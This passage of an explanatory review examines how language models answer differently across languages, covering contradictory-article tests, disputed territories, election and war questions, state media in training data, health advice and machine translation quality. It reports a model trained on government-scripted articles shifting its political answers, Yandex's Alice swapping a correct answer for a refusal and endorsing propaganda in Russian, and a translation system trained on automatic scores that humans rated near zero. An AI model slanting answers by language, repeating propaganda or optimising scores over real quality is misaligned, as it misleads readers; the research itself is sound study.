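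Each test ran twice to check whether language decided which name a model gave. The second run swapped the languages of the two contradictory sentences and the articles around them. If a model gives whichever name is in the English article, Delcroft in one run and Ashwren in the other, it is following English.

Language plainly matters more than Östling and Kurfalı's summary suggests. They write that other factors decided at least 90% of cases, but they compare the count for one pair of languages with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120 comparisons. GPT-5-mini followed the language in 97 of the 120 comparisons between English and Russian. Over all ten pairs, with 25,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 did so in 649 of 1,200 comparisons, or 54%. The lowest share was 10%, for Yi-1.5-9B, which often found neither name. Some of these cases will be chance, since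 any change to a text can change a model's answer.

As in WALDO, the question's language influenced which version the model chose. In comparisons that language decided, GPT-5.2 chose the Russian version over others 67% of the time when the question was in Russian, and at most 20% of the time otherwise. But it also strongly preferred English, a preference WALDO did not find in GPT-5.5. It chose the English version at least 87% of the time, whatever the question's language. The test material may have contributed to this preference, because all the articles were originally in English and machine-translated into the other four languages, and the invented surnames sound English.

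Most of the twelve models also tended not to choose the Russian version, even though they could generally find a fact in Russian text when nothing contradicted it. The amount of training text in each language can't fully explain these preferences, because several models preferred Turkish to English.

### Disputed territories

In WALDO, one of the two accounts is false, but that isn't the case in many real disagreements. The best-studied example is disputed territories. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) asked GPT-4 and several older models about 251 territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. When asked about Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims, the model answered "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic. The models answered from training alone, and the multiple-choice questions did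 not let them answer that a territory is disputed.

Li, Luo and colleagues repeated the questions with Wikipedia passages attached. When the passages were only in the question's language, the share of GPT-4o's answers that matched between languages fell slightly, from 79.9% to 77.2%. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 78.6% to 71.7%. Passages in all the relevant languages generally made answers more consistent, most clearly for Command-R, a model built to answer from supplied passages, which rose from 64.2% without passages to 78.7%.

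That seems to conflict with WALDO, where models had articles in both languages and still gave different answers. The likely reason is that Wikipedia passages about a disputed territory seldom contradict each other as directly as two dates do. GPT-4o classified only about a fifth of the passages as discussing the territory's status.

Even when the source is neutral, a model's answer can depend on the language of the question. The search found the same English passage about the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, for questions in every language tested, and the researchers judged it neutral. From that passage, GPT-4o concluded that the islands belong to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in Simplified Chinese.

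### What should the answer be?

A model could give the better-supported account in every language. This is clearly right for the date of van Nistelrooy's appointment, which is the same in every language. But it can be hard to judge which account has better support. Counting pages would favour whatever is common in English, and Östling and Kurfalı cite research in which repetition made models prefer unreliable sources to credible ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini tended to assign Crimea to Russia when it had no passages to read, but switched to Ukraine when given Wikipedia passages that mostly favoured Ukraine. Many people would call that an improvement, since much of the world rejects Russia's annexation, but a set of pro-Russian passages might have pushed the answer the other way.

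One reason for a model to favour sources in the reader's language is that the reader can more easily verify the answer. Someone who reads only Korean can check a Korean article but not a Bengali one. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch also accept that people may want answers that fit their own cultural norms, but they object to extending this to territory. Wedding customs can differ between countries without contradiction, but Ceuta can't belong to both Spain and Morocco. Language is also a poor guide to a reader's views, since most Arabic speakers are not Moroccan. Propagandists could exploit this preference for the reader's language by publishing a false account in the language of the people they want to mislead.

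The remaining option is to report the disagreement, as Ki and colleagues recommend when the evidence can't settle it. For Ceuta, the model can say that Spain governs the city and Morocco claims it, which is equally true in Spanish, Arabic and English. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch list a single controlling country for 161 of their 251 territories, so a similar sentence would work for most of them. For the other 90, the answer would have to explain who controls what, or say that control is unclear. This approach can create false balance by presenting an error, such as a mistyped date, as a controversy. An answer that listed every discrepancy between two Wikipedias would also be unreadable.

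A model can combine these approaches by stating what the evidence settles, describing what it doesn't settle in the same terms in every language, and linking to sources the reader can read. The links and wording would then depend on the reader's language, but the model's answer about who owns Ceuta would not.

People will still disagree about what counts as a fair description. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English, and reports that 15 were inconsistent. But at least two of those 15, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 Max, had the same result in both languages on every question. Llama passed nine of the ten and Qwen passed none. The criteria for passing are also contested. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, required answers to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and failed any that contained phrases such as "One China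 principle". An answer that explained Beijing's position in Beijing's own words, and then Taipei's, would fail.

Developers also have to choose a standard. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centric models, includes guidelines for writing training examples about sovereignty disputes. The guidelines call for balance and for fair representation of "the country's" claims, but they have no matching line about the other side's claims. If a model can't follow the guidelines safely and accurately, it must refuse to answer, which avoids taking a side but doesn't tell the reader that there is a dispute.

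## What have tests of public chatbots found?

Many of the experiments described so far used questions written for research, about invented bands or altered articles. Other researchers have asked the models the public uses practical questions about voting, war, news and medicine. Questions in English usually got better answers, but the gap ranged from more than 20 percentage points to nothing, and in a few cases the English answers were worse.

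### Voting rules in English and Spanish

The Pennsylvania ballot question was one of 200 that de la Fuente and colleagues put to their six models. They asked each question in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers, and published the results in September 2026. The set had 20 questions for each of ten US states. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, such as whether someone else can return your ballot. The other five contained or hinted at a false or misleading claim, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?"

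For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled full answers from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. They used a language model to compare each reply with the compiled answer and flag possible errors, and then seven analysts graded the replies by hand.

In one study, raters judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. (The study reports this drop of 16 percentage points as "16 percent", but relative to the English figure it is 23%.) Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones.

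| Model | Accurate and complete in English, % | Accurate and complete in Spanish, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | about 63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Sonnet are calculated from the reported drops and averages.

About 64% of the decline came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the omissions. Some Spanish answers used literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices.

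The gap was especially wide when voters asked whether they could vote by mail: 77% of the answers were complete in English, compared with 42% in Spanish. But the questions didn't always match. For Michigan, the English version also asked whether voters have to request a ballot before every election, and the Spanish version didn't. If the analysts held both to the same official answer, a Spanish reply could lose credit for leaving out something the question hadn't asked for. Only a tenth of the answers were about Michigan, so this mismatch explains at most 10 points of the 35-point gap.

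Some errors appeared in both languages. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. Seven of the 12 answers to that question were outdated or wrong.

Each question ran only once, so chance affects the scores of single models more than the overall average. GPT-5.5 gave 134 good answers out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish, a difference that could be luck. The overall averages cover 900 answers per language, so luck is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between them.

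It is less clear how well the scores reflect what voters see. The researchers reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their apps. For Muse Spark, they typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. They also chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or election controversies, so both the 71% and the 55% are probably lower than they would be nationwide.

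The language gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false or misleading claim. The models refuted 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish, a difference of about six answers out of 300. They affirmed the claim four times in English and seven times in Spanish. Muse Spark did better in Spanish, refuting 82% of the claims compared with 76% in English. A language model graded the answers. Analysts checked a 5% sample and judged its grades to be between 92% and 100% accurate, so the two-point difference is too small to mean much.

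One likely reason is that journalists have debunked claims about past election fraud many times. Refuting a claim is also easier than fully answering a question about mail voting, because a model can refute a claim with one correct fact, while a complete answer needs every relevant deadline and exception. The models did worse on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

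In a 2024 test by the AI Democracy Projects, 43% of English answers about the US election and more than half of the Spanish ones contained incorrect information (Salomon and Burke, 2024, *Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish*). The two tests used different models and grading, so comparing them doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved since then.

### Russia's war against Ukraine

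When a Spanish-speaking voter gets an incomplete answer, the omission is probably unintentional. With political questions, a company or government may want the answers to differ by language.

Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian policy researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, put the same seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions included who provoked the war, whether the US funded secret bioweapons labs in Ukraine, and whether Ukraine staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Samokhodskyi (2026) reports in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* that Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%). In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions.

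ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright in any of the three languages. Samokhodskyi criticizes them for false balance, which appeared in 5% to 19% of their answers. For example, Grok called the question of who provoked the war "highly contentious". These percentages combine all three languages, so they don't show whether the Western models were more evasive in one language than in another.

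The Chinese model DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%), calling Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation". Samokhodskyi describes its English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, while Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, describes them as mostly "fully or partially accurate". Whichever description is right, two answers are weak evidence of a pattern, since a second run might have produced none or four.

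The best evidence of deliberate restriction is a screen recording in which Samokhodskyi asked Alice, in English, whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice began to display a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal. Training on too little text, or on slanted text, would not cause this. Something checked the answer after the model wrote it, and somebody must have set up that check.

The six pro-Kremlin answers in Russian are harder to explain. Yandex may have trained Alice to give them, or Alice may have absorbed them from Russian text. Buyl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up an unusually large share of its training data. Local law and company policy also affect the answers it can give, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.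 Samokhodskyi asserts in the full headline of *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth* that Alice was "trained to lie". The project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is more careful and gives the aim as "not to prove intent or infer causality".

DeepSeek raises the same problem. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) asked it about Estonia's withdrawal from the 16+1, a forum for China and countries in central and eastern Europe. DeepSeek explained the reasons in English but not in Chinese. It might have followed a rule that applies only to Chinese answers, or the reasons might be scarce in Chinese text. But that scarcity can itself result from censorship, which removes material from the web before any company collects it, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes.

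### State media in the training text

American chatbots offer a better test of the training-data explanation, because their makers have less reason to follow Beijing's or Moscow's rules. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to the government, leader or country in question, without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt.

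They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. So GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers then used language models to judge answers from more chatbots. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company showed the stronger effect. The pattern also held for about 950 questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. It didn't hold for questions about the United States or Britain.

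These percentages measure how often one answer is more flattering than the other, not how much more flattering it is or whether either answer is false. If the Chinese answer lists a leader's achievements and the English answer lists abuses of power, both can be true.

Waight and colleagues then looked for the cause in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They searched about 190 million Chinese documents for long passages that also appeared in articles the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

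These matches outnumber copies of Chinese Wikipedia text by 12 to 1. The paper's most striking ratio, 41 to 1, counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only the pages on Wikipedia's own site.

They also tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The original training of Llama 2 13B, a small open model, included little Chinese, so they trained it further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had smaller effects.

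This experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but the effect is probably smaller in practice. Llama was trained on the articles at the end, when new text tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial model is trained on them mixed in with its other training text.

The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often a chatbot's answers were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. This correlation is what one would expect if controlled media were shaping the answers, but countries with little press freedom may also differ in other ways that affect the text available online.

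The chatbots in the paper date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern, as they explain in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority).

Answers also vary by developer. Waight and colleagues compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. Both models answered in Chinese, so the language of the question can't explain the difference. DeepSeek's training data, its later training and Chinese regulation are all possible causes.

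All of this could have happened without any government aiming its propaganda at chatbots, and Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any did in the past. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested the theory that Russian outlets flood the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them, and found little support for it. The chatbots tested, including Copilot and Grok-2, repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually flagging them.

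An earlier Institute for Strategic Dialogue test of four chatbots also found that language made little difference to how often they cited Russian sources about the war. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 for German and French, which had the lowest rates.

### Same-day news

News is a useful test of search because a model can't have learned about events after its training ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, from new articles by each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Every model answered all 2,100 questions with web search on.

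Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, so there was no general penalty for asking in a language other than English. The French questions came from BBC Afrique, which serves French-speaking Africa, so the result isn't limited to news from Europe.

All six models did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, accounts for some of the gap, but the other five still made 19.6 errors a day on Hindi questions, compared with 6.6 to 9.6 for each of the other languages.

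Each set of questions came from different articles, so the sets weren't parallel. BBC Hindi published more of the local, transport and education stories that models answer less accurately about in any language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the Hindi gap shrank but didn't disappear. The study therefore shows that questions about BBC Hindi's news got worse answers, but it doesn't establish that translating a question would change a model's answer.

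Some Hindi errors occurred because the model relied on an English source. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but models found English pages that gave 10% to 12% and answered from those. The researchers suggest that the sources measured different things at different times, so an answer marked wrong may have been a fair report of another figure. In WALDO the models were given both articles, but here they often never found the Hindi one.

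English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, a Hindi news site. Its rank therefore doesn't show heavy reliance on English. The errors are better evidence that search is the problem. Three language models classified 71.5% of all the errors, across the six languages, as failures to find relevant material or as answers based on a different source.

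The answer options also made the test easier than a normal conversation. In a one-day trial, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without them. The models were much easier to mislead than in the election study. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail about a recent event to the question, the most vulnerable model accepted it 64% of the time. Nobody had yet debunked these details, unlike many of the claims about US elections, so models may not refute new rumours as often as they refuted the election claims.

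### Health advice

Health studies have found smaller and less consistent differences. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources in Dental Emergency Management* tested five chatbots in English, Arabic and Chinese, with 1,820 answers per chatbot in each language. Language made no statistically significant difference for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.20 or Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-R1 was right 94.8% of the time in English and 90.8% in the other two languages. ChatGPT-5.2 was most accurate in Chinese, at 95.3%, and least accurate in English, at 92.1%.

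Chatbots can be about equally accurate in two languages overall but make more serious errors in one of them. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients with diabetes* compared answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with medical guidelines. Fasting changes when people eat, so some patients need to adjust their medicine to avoid dangerous blood sugar levels. The share of answers that fully followed the guidelines was almost the same in English (76.8%) and Arabic (77.5%). But 19 of the 138 Arabic answers contained harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines, compared with 11 of the 138 English ones.

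The study found no significant effect of language on accuracy, completeness or safety, and a difference of eight answers could be chance. But it tested so few answers that it could easily have missed a real difference of that size. ChatGPT gave harmful or contradictory advice in seven of 46 English answers and five of 46 Arabic ones, so the higher Arabic total came from the other two chatbots.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found that almost all the chatbots scored higher in English than in German, even though German has far more digital text than most languages. It also cites an earlier test by Jin and colleagues in which models gave better health answers in English than in Hindi, Chinese or Spanish.

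There is much less evidence for languages such as Hausa or Yorùbá. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes a shortage of tests that reflect care in clinics that have few resources and often work in languages other than English. AfriMedQA, a large set of African medical questions built to help fill this gap, is in English.

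## When does a translation or summary not match its source?

People who read little English often depend on software to translate or summarise English documents, such as the instructions a hospital sends home with a child. Software now translates about as well as professionals do for some languages, but for others most of its output contains errors that matter.

Omissions are among the hardest errors to see. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seattle Children's Hospital. The English text told patients who didn't feel well to take their rescue medicines. One translation mentioned not feeling well but left out the medicines. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked omissions only in the source text. Omitted words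 don't appear in the translation, so someone who reads only the translation has nothing to notice.

Software can also invent content. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines translations into English from languages including Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. In many cases the models invented the entire medical conversation. Some of the output was on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, so a doctor could read a plausible complaint that the patient never made. Models also sometimes refuse to translate, which is at least obvious to the reader. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) lists threatening language among the reasons they give, and an asylum seeker's statement may well quote threats.

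A one-word error in a number or negation can change the meaning of an instruction. Dropping "not" from "do not remove the dressing" reverses it, and mistranslating "day" as "hour" turns "twice a day" into "twice an hour". The Japan Times (2023) reports incorrect time frames in US asylum applications, along with names that software translated as months of the year.

Wrong terms and names can fit smoothly into a sentence. In another translation from the Seattle study, parents had to check the position of a "test tube" before each feeding. The correct term was "nasogastric tube", a tube that carries food through the nose to the stomach. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes summaries of an English article that mentioned a Scottish Cup semi-final. The German summary was correct, but the Hungarian one called the match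 the final, and the Turkish one placed it in the "Champions Cup".

A summary can also change how certain a claim sounds. One article in the same study reported that a man was accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile, which he denied. When a model translated the article into Korean and then summarised it, the summary mentioned sanctions "due to manipulation", as if the manipulation were a fact. When the same model summarised the English article directly in Korean, it mentioned only suspicions. Both summaries are in Korean, so the difference comes from the method.

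All of these errors can occur in fluent prose, because translation programs and language models learn to produce likely sentences. Clumsy prose isn't a reliable sign of error either. In the Seattle study, the software's Spanish was noticeably less fluent than the professionals' (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.20), but it kept the meaning almost as well (4.46, compared with 4.54).

### What human graders found

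Martos and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, on 34 sets of real discharge instructions, which they divided into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators graded each section without knowing whether a person or the software had translated it. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

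| Language | Sections with such an error: software, % | Sections: professionals, % | Whole sets with such an error: software, % | Whole sets: professionals, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |

The same person graded both versions of each section, so strict grading can't easily explain the gap between the software and professional translations. Differences between languages are less certain, because each language had its own graders. But the Somali graders found slightly fewer serious errors in the professional translations than the Chinese and Vietnamese graders did, so they weren't unusually harsh.

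Patients never received the software's translations, so the study measures risk rather than harm. It also provides little evidence about chatbots, because the hospital used a dedicated translation system. The hospital had considered a language model but decided against it, partly because its informatics leaders feared it would invent content.

In another hospital study, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, medical translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 also did better than Google Translate in Albanian. The two Vietnamese results don't necessarily conflict, because "harmful" is a narrower category than "clinically impactful", which includes errors that only delay care.

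Error rates also depend on the unit that researchers count. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. That result is closer than it looks to the finding of errors in 52% of Chinese sections, because a section of 30 to 80 words might contain two to five sentences. If one sentence in ten had an error, and errors were independent, between 19% and 41% of such sections would contain at least one.

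Of the languages in these hospital studies, only Somali has little digital text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested two more African languages. Hausa has about 58 million speakers, and Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, has about 2.3 million. Three evaluators per language, most of them native speakers, rated translations of 50 English sentences on a scale from 1 to 5.

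| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

The model rated best for Hausa was nearly useless for Fongbe, and the top-rated model for Fongbe came last for Hausa. The label "low-resource" is therefore too broad to predict whether a translation will be usable. These rankings use average ratings, not error rates, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The Fongbe evaluators rated their own ability to read the language at only 3 out of 5, because few schools teach written Fongbe.

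The largest recent comparison comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected translations from 60 systems, and people graded the leading ones in 16 language pairs. For most pairs, professional translators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. For Bhojpuri, for example, they graded about 190 passages from each system twice.

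Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translation, even though the organisers had chosen difficult texts. Gemini also did well outside the best-resourced languages. From English into Bhojpuri, an Indian language related to Hindi, it scored 94.9, compared with 92.6 for the human translation and 75.6 for NLLB, a dedicated translation model for 200 languages.

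Icelandic was harder, with the human translation scoring 87.5, Gemini 77.6 and NLLB only 24.1. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. The Maasai graders barely agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri). Either the human translation or the grading was very poor, so the Maasai scores are almost no use for judging Gemini.

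There is much less evidence on how often each kind of error occurs. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* found no existing data that labelled the different kinds of invented content in language models' translations. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) covers a narrower range of languages than intended because too few language-model translations had human annotations.

### One article, 24 languages

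Ryu and colleagues had four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, summarise 200 English news articles in 24 languages, from Spanish to Khmer. A language model then graded how well each summary matched its source, on a scale up to 5. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote its summaries directly in the target language, it averaged 4.57 for high-resource languages and 4.08 for low-resource ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B dropped from 3.65 to 1.26.

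Translating the whole article before summarising it sometimes made the summary much worse. In the low-resource group, Tiny-Aya-Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, scored 2.02 this way and 3.25 when it summarised directly. Ryu and colleagues suggest that errors in the long translation carried over into the summary. All of these scores depend on how well the judge handles each language, and the models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

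### How automatic quality scores work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on automatic scores. BLEU, one of the oldest, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation, usually written by a person. If the reference is "Call the doctor if the fever returns", the correct translation "Ring the doctor if the fever comes back" shares five of its eight words with the reference. The wrong translation "Call the doctor if the fever falls" shares six of its seven. Another score, chrF++, also compares short runs of letters, which gives partial credit for related forms of a word, such as the Hausa "littafi" (book) and "littattafai" (books).

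A newer score, COMET, is designed to compare meanings. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, an encoder turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. A second program, trained on people's ratings of earlier translations, converts these numbers into a score. COMET works only if the encoder produces different numbers for texts with different meanings.

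Adjovi and colleagues found that COMET gave its highest score for Fongbe translation to Qwen2.5-7B, which came last on BLEU with 0.53 out of 100. They had considered Qwen's translations too poor to show to human raters. COMET's encoder was not trained on Fongbe, and a related encoder represented different Fongbe texts almost identically, with an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1. But Hausa texts were about as similar (0.995), and COMET correctly ranked Qwen last in Hausa, so this similarity can't fully explain COMET's error in Fongbe.

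Bad references may have lowered the scores. Adjovi and colleagues took their references from text collected automatically from the web. In a sample of 50, about a third of the Fongbe references were religious, and three had severe problems. One "Fongbe" reference was Chinese in Latin letters and another was garbled characters, so a perfect translation would score badly against either.

COMET can also miss complete failures in a language that scholars know well. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts gave ChatGPT's translation of one ancient Greek medical passage a score of zero, while COMET scored it at 73.3%.

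Training a system to raise its automatic scores can make the problem worse. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT25's automatic ranking for every language pair except Bhojpuri. But human graders gave its translations from English into Egyptian Arabic 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1's. Kocmi and colleagues point out that it was trained with two automatic scores as a reward. The low grade may also be due to writing in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which would explain why several other systems scored as badly or worse.

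Automatic scores aren't always less reliable in languages with less training data. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), COMET and a similar score agreed with human raters better than BLEU did, although neither was trained on rated Esperanto translations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that automatic scores agreed with native speakers at least as well in Bengali as in Thai or Chinese. But the agreement was weak in all three, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese.

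Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, compares such judges with older scores on 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. The best judge agreed with people about which of two translations was better, or that they were tied, 51% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a score based on BLEU.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other for some languages and subjects. Agreement was still well below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, particularly for low-resource languages. When annotators are unreliable, a model's agreement with them doesn't show that the model is right.

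### Asylum papers

An error in an asylum application can hurt the applicant's case because officials compare an applicant's statements and may treat a mismatch as a sign of lying. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* describes a Pashto speaker whose written statement allegedly changed from "I" to "we" in machine translation. The statement no longer matched her spoken account, and a US agency denied the claim. Futurism, retelling a Guardian report, describes another applicant whose claim failed after software translated one of her words as "boss".

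Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in 2023 that one translator estimated he had seen machine-translation problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. He may have received an unusually high share of cases with such problems. He belonged to Respond Crisis Translation, a group that supplies human translators and is a source for much of the other reporting. Its members see these documents firsthand, but they also compete with the software. The cases make it plausible that a mistranslation can cause someone to lose an asylum claim, but they can't show how often this happens. They also predate today's models, so the rate may have changed.

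### Small Wikipedias

Machine translation can also put errors into text that thousands of people read. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia after taking it over. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are also estimates, but they come from people who work on the editions.

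AI translations can include invented content. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that contributors paid to translate articles with AI had added unsourced sentences and swapped one source for another. Wikipedia editors noticed and restricted several of the contributors, but a small language edition may have no editors to do this.

Many people worry that this will become a loop, in which a bad translation enters a small Wikipedia, a developer trains a model on it, and the model produces more bad translations, some of which end up on Wikipedia. There is good evidence for the early steps. Machine translations get into small editions, and developers train on Wikipedia, which was the training text for mBERT, one of the early models described above.

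Some evidence also suggests that poor articles make models worse. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* filtered every non-English edition and found text in the wrong language, repeated placeholder articles and a lot of bot-written content. Models trained on the filtered text mostly matched or outperformed models trained on the full text, with the largest gains for the lower-quality editions. But the filter was designed for noisy web text and would probably miss a fluent article with a mistranslated date, so the result doesn't show how much harm such articles do.

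The rest of the loop is inference, because none of these studies followed a mistranslated fact from an article into a model's answers and then back into Wikipedia. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted news changed a small model's answers, but that took thousands of articles with a similar slant. One wrong date in one article may have no effect. The risk is probably greater for vocabulary and grammar, because a model that learns a language largely from bad translations will be trained on the same mistakes many times.

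## Why does a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

A model that gives a fact in English but gets it wrong in Chinese has usually learned the fact, so the failure must come between the question and the answer. Researchers who look inside models have found failures early on, when the model has to recognise a name, and at the end, when it has to put the answer into words. Others argue that the model usually ranks the same answer first in both languages, but with less confidence in one. Other evidence suggests that small models learn facts almost separately in each language.

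When someone asks a model in Chinese what the capital of Canada is, the model splits the question into word fragments and turns each fragment into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers (32 in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023) adjusts these lists in turn. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with every fragment in its vocabulary and gives each fragment a probability. In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), LLaMA2's leading candidate in the middle layers was the English word "Ottawa", but the model then answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

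### Following the answer through the layers

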